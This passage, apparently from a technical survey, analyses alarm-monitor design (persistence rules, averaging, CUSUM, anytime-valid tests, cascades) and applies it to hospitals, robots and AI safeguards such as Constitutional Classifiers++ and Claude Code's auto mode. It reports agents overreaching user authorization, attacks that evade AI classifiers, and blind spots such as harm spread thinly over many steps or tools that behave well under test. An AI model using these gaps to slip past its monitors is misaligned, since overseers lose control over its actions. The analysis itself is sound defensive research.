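Requiring three positive checks in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to one in 8,000, but the monitor misses more than a quarter of dangers. If the danger lasts for six checks, recall rises to 95% because there are more chances to get three in a row. Requiring two positive checks out of three gives higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single check, because the monitor uses three readings instead of one, but the alarm can't come before the second check.

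These figures depend heavily on errors being independent, which they aren't when false alarms cluster, as during a database migration. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of the time, 100 times as often as with independent errors. Correlation also reduces the loss of recall, since a danger that the monitor detects once probably looks much the same at the next check. If every check in the group had the same result, the false-positive rate would stay at 5% and recall at 90%, and the rule would only delay the alarm.

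Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, give an engineering reason for waiting before raising an alarm. Aircraft designers remove single points of failure, so one wrong prediction by an AI component should not cause an accident by itself. Persistent errors are more worrying because another part of the system may fail while they last. Kaakai and Raffi propose a monitor for the recent past that would detect, for example, an output that has started to oscillate, but they report no results for it. Their argument doesn't apply to a coding agent that can delete a shared branch with one command.

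### Alarm delays in hospitals

A hospital monitor can apply the same idea by waiting a few seconds before it sounds, and staying silent if the reading returns to normal. *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) estimated how many alarms this would prevent. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) reports that an observer sat in the room of a patient on a ventilator for about nine hours on each of 24 days and logged 1,214 alarms. Staff acted on 23% of them within five minutes. Half of all alarms lasted 17 seconds or less, and a third stopped by themselves with no staff in the room.

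A 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alarms that nobody acted on, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. If the monitor could also detect washing, repositioning and similar care, the reduction would have been only slightly larger, at 71% (from 934 alarms to 274).

The researchers calculated these figures from the recorded durations and did not try the delay on patients. They also classified alarms by what staff did, so if nurses missed a real emergency, its alarm would count as one worth removing. Pierson thinks a delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded immediately.

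Other hospitals have studied oxygen alarms, which sound when a patient's blood oxygen saturation falls below a limit. Lowering that limit has the same effect as raising the threshold on a danger score. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes an analysis of more than 150,000 hours of recordings from general wards. Lowering the limit from 88% to 80% reduced alarms by 88%, and adding a 15-second delay removed 71% of the remaining alarms. The same delay reduced pulse alarms by about 80%.

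If the limit is lowered to 80%, the monitor gives no alarm for a patient whose saturation stays at 83% all night, whereas a delay makes it miss a fall to 70% that lasts ten seconds. To choose between these changes, a designer needs to know whether the depth or the duration of a fall does more harm, which can't be judged from the number of alarms each change removes.

Many published figures combine the effects of the alarm limit and the delay. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, cites a reduction in alarms of more than 80% from an 88% oxygen saturation limit and a 15-second delay. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* estimates that 20 babies with lung disease, monitored at home, would have a median of 23 alarms in eight hours at the usual settings, and less than one with an 80% limit and a 15-second delay.

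There is less evidence about patient outcomes. Welch (2011), in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue*, writes that emergency calls and transfers to intensive care fell dramatically at Dartmouth with an 80% limit and a 15-second delay. Welch was a vice president of Masimo, a company with an interest in such monitors. Dartmouth used the settings for continuous patient surveillance, which may itself explain the improvement.

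### Moving averages

A moving-average rule compares the mean of the last *n* scores with the threshold. Unlike a persistence rule, it takes into account how far each score was above or below the threshold.

In the two-curve model, averaging four independent scores reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the means at 0 and 3. The table shows the effect when the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the means, and the danger has lasted for the whole window.

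| What the monitor compares with 1.5 | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 6.7% | 93% |
| Mean of 4 independent scores | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Mean of 4 scores with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.9% | 97% |
| Mean of 16 scores with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.0% | 98% |

Averaging reduces false alarms by a factor of 50 if the errors are independent, but by only slightly more than half if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, quadrupling the window reduces them little further, and even an infinitely long window would leave a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

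A window can also be too long. If a danger lasts for four checks and the window covers 16, the average rises only to about 0.75, so the monitor almost always misses the danger at this threshold.

#### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such classifier, a linear probe that needs almost no extra computing power. It multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, and an alarm at any token counts as an alarm for the whole answer. The probe therefore has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm on a long harmless answer.

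To reduce the harm from isolated spikes, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. The scores are logits, so zero means a probability of 50% and negative numbers mean lower probabilities. If one token in a chemistry lesson scores 8 and the 15 around it score −4, the average is −3.25, and the probe doesn't raise an alarm. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2, so consistent moderate evidence counts for more than one extreme token.

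In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average:

new average = β × current score + (1 − β) × old average

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly old scores lose influence. This version stores only one number between tokens, while a 16-token window stores 16.

Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores. This weighting lets the probe score the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty, but still heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

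The researchers tested these choices in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The test data were about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. The researchers set the threshold for each version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then compared how many attacks each version missed. The version with neither smoothing nor weighting missed the most. Adding either one helped, and the version with both missed the fewest, about 1.4% of successful attacks. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

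In the ablation, smoothing gave this probe a better curve, so a designer could choose either higher recall or fewer false alarms. The ablation doesn't show how many false alarms smoothing would remove at a fixed recall. The exchanges were recorded before the test, so nobody could adapt to the smoothed probe. In production, an alarm from the probe goes to a second classifier instead of stopping the answer.

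#### TRIM and missed objects on the road

Smoothing helps much less when successive readings contain nearly the same information. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a self-driving car's object detector, which finds vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans. The monitor is meant to recognize scans in which the detector has missed something in the road ahead. It uses summary statistics of the detector's activations, such as the mean and the maximum, from several successive frames half a second apart. A small neural network learns to combine these statistics, so it could in principle find patterns that a plain average would lose.

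The test set contained 6,019 frames, and the detector missed at least one object in 918 of them. The table gives the results for the best version, which uses four frames. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the number of frames.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |
| 99% | 92% to 95% (all versions) | 16% |

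An alarm on every frame would have a precision of 15%. At 99% recall, the monitor is barely better than that.

An otherwise identical version that saw only one frame had a false-positive rate of 81.8% at 95% recall. Using four frames therefore prevented about 300 of 4,170 false alarms and raised precision from 17% to 18%. The researchers also varied the number of frames for a version that read an additional layer of the detector. Its false-positive rate at 95% recall was 82.6% with one frame, 79.8% with two, 82.7% with four, and 77.4% with eight. Retraining the four-frame version with different random seeds moved its result by about 1.7 percentage points, so some of these differences may be noise.

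Correlation between frames probably explains much of this. If a parked van hides a cyclist in one frame, it hides the cyclist in the next frame too, so checking the same activations again adds little. The monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it recognized current ones, which is consistent with misses lasting several frames.

Using past frames also doesn't fix a score that tends to fall as danger rises. The researchers used low detector confidence as a danger score, and it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suspect this is because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence. Averaging the score over four frames lowered the AUROC to 0.423.

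The larger window improves TRIM and adds only about 0.05 milliseconds of computing time. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as supporting evidence for other safeguards, not as an alarm by itself.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A moving average forgets everything older than its window. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, instead keeps a running total that can grow for as long as the evidence continues:

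*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The current score, *x*ₜ, is measured in standard deviations from the harmless average. The monitor subtracts an allowance, *k*, from the running total *S*ₜ at every check, so the total drifts back towards zero while nothing is wrong. It raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds the threshold *h*. Designers usually set *k* to half the size of the shift they want to detect.

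The following trace uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. From the fourth check on, a fault raises the scores by about one standard deviation.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *x* | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Total *S* | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

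The total passes 5 at check 13, ten checks after the fault began. No single score exceeds 2.1, so a monitor that raised an alarm only when a score exceeded 3 would have missed the fault.

Because a CUSUM runs continuously, engineers describe it by its average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm. They want this to be long when nothing is wrong and short after a fault. The table gives the standard values for independent, normally distributed scores.

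| Rule | Checks to a false alarm | Checks to detect a shift of 1 | Checks to detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above 3 | 740 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

With *h* at 5, the CUSUM detects the small shift more than four times as fast as the single-check rule and also raises fewer false alarms. Rules that watch for shifts in both directions raise false alarms twice as often, about every 370 checks for the single-check rule and every 465 for the CUSUM. Lowering *h* to 4 speeds up detection by two checks on average but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. For the large shift, the CUSUM is slightly slower than the single-check rule.

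The figure of 930 is reliable only if successive scores are independent. A database migration that raised harmless scores by one standard deviation for 30 commands would look exactly like the fault in the trace, and the CUSUM would usually raise an alarm before the migration ended. A designer can calibrate *h* on recorded safe episodes instead of relying on the table. This keeps false alarms within the budget, but if migrations are common, it requires a higher *h*, which slows detection.

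### Tests that stay valid however often the monitor looks

A CUSUM always raises a false alarm eventually. Ordinary statistical tests have the same problem when they are repeated as data arrive. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, repeating it after each of 100 observations raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 37%.

An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode at or below a chosen limit α, however often the monitor looks. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that something is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α units, which is 20 for α = 5%. If nothing is wrong, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20 under any betting strategy.

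Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply this to robots and other controlled systems. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns a non-negative number to each state. It must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. So if *B* starts at 0.1, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most 10%. But engineers increasingly learn *B* from data, and it may stop being valid when the floor is slippery or a motor wears out.

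The monitor tests whether *B* tends to rise. At each step, it multiplies its accumulated evidence *M* by

1 + λ × (change in *B*)

where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor must choose λ before it sees the next change. If *B* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the evidence by 1.1 and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. If every step multiplied the evidence by 1.1, it would take 32 steps to reach 20.

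The researchers make λ larger when *B* has recently been rising and set it to zero when *B* has been falling. Each step reduces the weight of earlier changes by 8%. Otherwise, a long fall early in an episode could hide a later rise.

Unlike the ranking method, the test needs no recorded safe episodes. In simulations with a valid certificate and a 5% limit, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes from each of 1,000 starting states. The worst starting state had false alarms in 0.9% of its episodes.

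A false alarm here means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid, so an alarm raised when the certificate is invalid but the system is safe does not count as false. In one simulation, the researchers added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid but never pushed the system out of the safe region, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of episodes. Those alarms were correct about the certificate, but an operator who had to stop the machine each time would call them false. The guarantee covers only one episode at a time, so false alarms add up over many episodes unless the designer divides the limit among the episodes.

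#### Early alarms and patient ones

Cao and colleagues let the alarm threshold change during an episode. A patient monitor requires very strong evidence at first, which prevents alarms over brief disturbances such as a drone wobbling after take-off. An impatient monitor raises an alarm on weaker evidence at the start.

They tested this on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, the same kind of model as those in *RESCUE*. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a bottle on a rack, while injected faults rotated its commands or pushed its hand. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The table shows how many of the 180 faulty runs left the permitted workspace.

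| Evidence needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 83 |
| 546 at the start, falling to 10 | 10% | 65 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 |
| 3.7 at the start, rising to 10 | 27% | 19 |

Raising alarms earlier prevented more exits but required weakening the guarantee. The researchers prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable with a preset threshold. If the threshold ever drops below 1/α, some system with a valid certificate will have more false alarms than α allows.

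With the impatient threshold, the monitor raised alarms in 137 of the 180 runs, although at most 83 of them would have left the workspace. At least 54 alarms therefore stopped an arm that would have stayed inside. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. The stops reduced the number of runs that completed their task only from 12 to 10, because the faults had already ruined most runs. With rarer or milder faults, unnecessary stops would do more harm.

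### Rules about order, and hidden states

Some monitors track events instead of adding up scores. Kekatos and colleagues use temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events, to write rules that require approval before risky actions. A monitor for such a rule only needs to record whether an approval has occurred. Other versions of the logic include times and measurements, so a hospital could write its alarm delay as "the pulse stays above 140 for 15 seconds".

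These monitors apply their rules exactly as written, so their alarms are easy to explain. They help only if the history contains the event that the rule checks for, such as an approval, and the AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals.

A monitor can also use its history to estimate something it can't observe directly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a truck is on the runway as a plane approaches, and the plane's camera detects a truck there in 80% of images when it is present and 10% when it is absent. If the truck stays where it is and the camera's errors are independent, one detection raises the probability that the truck is on the runway to 7.5%, a second to 39% and a third to 84%. A fourth image that shows the runway clear lowers it to 53%. A hidden Markov model performs this calculation while allowing for the truck's movements between images.

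The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. Skurka and colleagues compared ordinary hidden Markov models, which use a single value for each probability, with their own models, which use ranges. In a simulation of two robots avoiding each other, the ordinary models underestimated the risk in almost half of the test cases, usually only slightly. In a simulation with rarely visited situations, the ordinary models sometimes gave a low estimate when the risk was high. The models with ranges almost always erred towards caution. But on the two largest airport simulations, no method came close to the ideal monitor. The researchers suspect this was partly because violations were so rare in the data.

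### A danger that leaves no time

A stateful monitor can work only if its detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time between the first sign of danger and the harm. If a car's sensors first show a pedestrian two seconds before impact and braking takes 1.5 seconds, half a second is left for detection. At ten checks a second, that allows five checks, while the CUSUM in the table needs about ten to detect a small shift. Checking more often gives more readings, but readings taken closer together are more strongly correlated.

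Waiting for evidence to build up can make an alarm come too late. In some of Cao and colleagues' runs with a strong push or reversed commands, the robot arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking is a more serious example, because a car going 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres in that time.

A coding agent may do all its damage with a single command, such as one that deletes a shared branch. A rule that requires three suspicious commands in a row before raising an alarm would miss it.

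The usual remedy is to add a second, higher threshold for single checks, as Pierson suggests for stopped hearts. In the two-curve model, adding an immediate alarm at a score of 4 to the CUSUM would cause one extra false alarm in about 32,000 checks, compared with one in 930 from the CUSUM itself. If a command comes from a distribution with a mean of 5, the extra threshold catches it immediately 84% of the time, while the CUSUM, starting from zero, does so 31% of the time. The extra threshold doesn't help with a sudden danger that scores only 2. For such dangers, a designer must either accept more false alarms at single checks or make the action reversible, so that a later alarm is still useful.

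### Harm built from harmless-looking steps

Remembering earlier commands can also raise a monitor's recall. An agent might read a configuration file that contains a password, copy some of its text into a report, and upload the report to a public site. Programmers do each of these things every day, so a monitor that judged each command alone would need a very low threshold to stop any of them.

Suppose a harmful task takes 20 steps, whose scores average one standard deviation above normal. A single-check threshold of 3 has a 2.3% chance of catching each step and a 37% chance of catching at least one. The CUSUM with *h* = 5 detects the task more than 90% of the time, with fewer false alarms. A rule requiring three consecutive scores above 3 would almost never detect it. Memory helps here if the monitor adds up weak evidence instead of requiring repeated strong evidence.

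Some evidence for this comes from language models. Cunningham and colleagues compared a safeguard that judged Claude's questions and answers separately with one that read each answer together with the conversation before it. An answer that looks harmless alone can look harmful when read with the question. They paid testers to search for ways past each safeguard, and counted a serious vulnerability when one strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the first safeguard and two in 226,000 against the second. The second safeguard also refused fewer requests in ordinary use, 0.038% compared with 0.073%.

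With context, the rate of serious vulnerabilities was about half as high, but there were so few of them that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. The safeguard with context also used a larger model to read the answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

A CUSUM can miss a harmful task that is spread over a long working day, because its total may never get near the threshold. The total falls by 0.5 on average with each harmless check, so three ordinary commands roughly cancel one that scores 2. A smaller allowance *k* makes the total fall more slowly, but it also lets harmless fluctuations accumulate. A rule that required approval for every upload after the agent had read a password would stay in force for the rest of the session, but it would also interrupt every legitimate upload in that time.

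## Checking an alarm a second time before acting

A conservative threshold interrupts less work if its alarms trigger a second check instead of a block. In a cascade, a lightweight first monitor checks every event and passes the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate second monitor. The system blocks an event only if the second monitor also flags it. A false alarm from the first monitor usually causes only one extra check, which the user may not notice.

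### How the error rates combine

Let *r*₁ and *f*₁ be the first monitor's recall and false-positive rate. Of the events that reach the second monitor, let *r*₂ be the share of dangerous ones that it flags, and *f*₂ the share of harmless ones. The system blocks an event only if both monitors flag it, so

combined recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

combined false-positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

In the two-curve model, a monitor with 99% recall raises false alarms on 25% of harmless events. Suppose a second monitor checks these alarms, flagging 95% of the dangerous events it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together, the two monitors have 94% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Raising the first monitor's threshold until its recall fell to 94% would only reduce its false-positive rate to about 7%.

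Combined recall can't exceed *r*₁, because the second monitor never checks the dangerous events that the first one misses. If the first monitor misses 10% of dangerous events, the cascade misses at least 10%, even with a perfect second monitor. The first monitor therefore needs higher recall than the designer wants from the whole system. If the second monitor flags 97% of the dangerous events it receives, the first needs about 98% recall for the cascade to reach 95%.

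Designers have to measure *r*₂ and *f*₂ on events that the first monitor flagged. The harmless events among these tend to look dangerous, so a second monitor that wrongly flags 1% of all events may wrongly flag a much larger share of them.

### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage cascade for the commands that its classifier checks. The cautious first stage decides whether to flag a command without reasoning about it. If it flags the command, the second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the full cascade in March 2026. The table applies these rates to 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous.

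| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms | about 850 | about 40 |
| Dangerous commands caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless commands it receives, but also 11% of the dangerous ones. It removes about 780 false alarms for each additional miss. By the rule for setting thresholds, which assumes that every false alarm is equally bad, an owner who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should block on the first stage alone. But at the first stage's false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach auto mode's limit of 20 denials after about 235 harmless commands, and long tasks would be impossible without a user present.

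Raising the first stage's threshold could also remove these false alarms, but it would catch far fewer dangerous commands. If the first stage's scores were normally distributed for both harmless and dangerous commands, a threshold that wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands would catch about 59% of dangerous ones, compared with 83% for the cascade.

Lowering the first threshold wouldn't help much either. On the same assumption, 99% recall in the first stage would send about 29% of harmless commands to the second stage, more than three times as many as now. If the second stage still cleared 11% of the dangerous commands it received, overall recall would rise only from 83% to 88%. It might rise less, because the newly flagged dangerous commands would look the most harmless and the second stage might clear more of them.

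The 17% miss rate is uncertain (roughly 9% to 30%) because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions. The increase in misses from the second stage is even less certain, since the difference between 6.6% and 17% is five or six actions. Misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, from 1.8% after the first stage to 5.7% after both.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite shared history. Approval of a similar command earlier in the session also doesn't cover the next one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

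*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of judgment. It keeps the requested operation and the policy fixed and changes only the evidence that somebody authorized the operation. A guard that considers only how dangerous an operation is will get some versions wrong.

### Requests that leave the target unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent could touch. Their 128 prompts covered four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and whether they concerned production systems. One of the vaguer prompts was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

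For each prompt, a fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which targets the user had authorized. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in an isolated container with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another language model checked each action against the authorized targets, and a human checker agreed with its judgment on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

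| | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the classifier checked | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits, which it doesn't check | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode therefore missed 81% of unsafe actions overall and 70% of those that reached the classifier. It also blocked safe commands about as often as unsafe ones, so across the whole test a block was not evidence that a command was unsafe. The pooled figures slightly understate how well the classifier distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones, because 13 of the 22 false alarms came from restarting services, where the agent often retried a blocked command and each retry counted again. In job cancellation, the classifier blocked 15 of 30 unsafe commands and 6 of 17 safe ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart there.

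These miss rates are far higher than Anthropic's 17% mainly because the cases are harder. Ji and colleagues placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other, so most decisions depended on whether the user had consented, which is the question auto mode's second stage gets wrong. In one case, the user had authorized the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The classifier couldn't look up who owned each job, because Anthropic removes the output of earlier commands from the classifier's input to keep out planted instructions.

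Anthropic's 52 cases, by contrast, came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. That set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, so its cases may be easier than average. Auto mode's miss rate was even lower, at 11%, on the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers. Ji and colleagues describe their result as a stress test that doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

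The rest of the gap comes from file edits. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check because version control can reverse them. In the test, that folder also held files that recorded the state of the jobs and stored objects, and the agent edited those files directly when it couldn't find the usual command. This may happen less often in projects where the real tools are installed, but with any first stage, overall recall can't exceed the share of unsafe actions that reach the classifier, however good the classifier is. Here that share was 64%. The classifier caught 30% of those actions, for an overall recall of 19%.

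For production systems, auto mode caught 25% of unsafe actions instead of 12%, but it also wrongly blocked 35% of safe ones instead of 9%. A lower threshold would have roughly the same effect. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 without any checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Giving the classifier more information

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a retest with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. For example, its input now includes whether a push is going to a public or private destination and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, which changes the user hasn't saved.

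Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement comes from attacks that Anthropic had studied, but the gain on the unseen set suggests that the revision also helps against new attacks.

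Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its model does unprompted. The announcement also gives no false-positive rate for the revised classifier. Knowing where a push is going should help the classifier separate safe pushes from dangerous ones, but without that rate we can't tell how much of the gain came from better separation and how much from blocking more pushes.

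### Why the second check should make different errors

Auto mode's two stages use the same model and input, and differ only in the final instruction. This saves money because the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation. But if the input doesn't show who owns a job, extra reasoning won't reveal it.

Suppose two monitors each have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the system blocks an event only if both flag it. If the second monitor always agrees with the first, adding it changes nothing. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.25% and recall falls to 81%. The best pair would have independent false alarms but the same misses, which would keep recall at 90%.

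Designers can rarely arrange that, but they can avoid some of the loss by averaging the two scores instead of requiring two separate alarms. The system can then block an event that one monitor scores as very dangerous, even if the other monitor's score is slightly too low to raise an alarm. The table shows the effect when both monitors score every event, each is as good as the one in the two-curve model, and the threshold on the average score is set for 99% recall.

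| Correlation between the two monitors' errors | False-positive rate at 99% recall |
|---|---|
| 1 (the second repeats the first) | 25% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0 | 2.8% |

A bad monitor's mistakes make it disagree with a good one, so disagreement alone isn't a reason to choose a monitor. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) discusses an experiment by Koran and colleagues with twelve monitors, all built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini. Groups chosen purely for how much their members disagreed did worse than groups chosen at random. Nearly 95% of the varied groups of five did better than one call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost, but these groups didn't consistently beat one call to the much stronger GPT-5.1.

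Two monitors may also share misses but not false alarms, or the reverse. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) therefore measures separately which monitors wrongly approve the same payments and which wrongly reject the same ones. It tests twelve small models from four families, using three different sources of evidence. When a second monitor checks the first one's alarms, shared wrong rejections are the greater problem because the second check doesn't remove those false alarms.

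### Running the command before deciding

The text of a command may not show what it will do. For example, "make clean" deletes whatever the project's build file lists under that name, which could be temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approver called Caper that runs the command first to see its effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files change and which connections the command attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

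In one test, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration tool also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues also built a set of 102 tasks in which a tool that the user wants to run secretly deletes or overwrites another file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is a false alarm. The researchers gave one approver model different kinds of evidence.

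| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | none |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

To predict the effects, a model read the command and any scripts it called, then described what they would probably do. Prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation did (the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks), but it removed no false alarms. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one. Observed effects removed nearly all the false alarms because they included the one fact that distinguished the dangerous tasks from their twins.

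The approver also has to be separate from the agent. In another system, the agent that proposed the command saw a summary of the file changes afterwards and could undo them. It undid changes in 66 of 102 runs, but 35.3% of runs still ended in harm. In 33 of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, the damage remained.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm. They set its classifier to use an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so this figure doesn't measure the product that people use. Any classifier that reads only the text could plausibly fail this way, since the dangerous command and its safe counterpart are worded identically.

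The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 1.0% in ordinary work. The 1.0% figure counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool, and the harm in these tasks is always damage to a file the user never mentioned. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the harm rate fell from 19.7% without an approver to 6.7% with Caper, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of the benchmark's tasks, but nobody knows how many of those blocks were mistaken because the tasks have no safe twins.

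A determined attacker could also write a tool that behaves well when it detects a test environment, or that does its damage later. The benchmarks contain no such attackers.

Caper runs every command in its sandbox. Running only the commands that a cheap first stage flags would save time, but a first stage that reads only the command's text might pass "make migrate" as routine, and the command would skip the sandbox. To keep the sandbox's benefit, the first stage would have to flag any command that runs code it can't read.

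### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's weapons classifiers also form a cascade, in which the linear probe with smoothed scores checks every exchange with almost no added computation. Cunningham and colleagues tested this version in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic that doesn't affect users. Over a month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the cascade flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

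Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the second classifier to a manager who receives doubtful cases. It describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and says this is 87% lower than the original system's rate. But 0.05% is the share of all queries that the cascade would refuse, including any it should refuse, so the false-positive rate could be lower.

The 87% also depends on the comparison used. The original system's 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper that introduced Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous generation with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, and their own comparison gives it a much lower figure.

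| System | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final cascade with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final cascade's refusal rate was about a third below 0.073%, but more than a third above the intermediate cascade's. Its main advantage over the intermediate cascade is that it uses less compute. Testers also found serious vulnerabilities at a lower rate, one in 198,000 attempts compared with five in 569,000, but chance could easily produce that difference.

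A cascade's average cost per event is

cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

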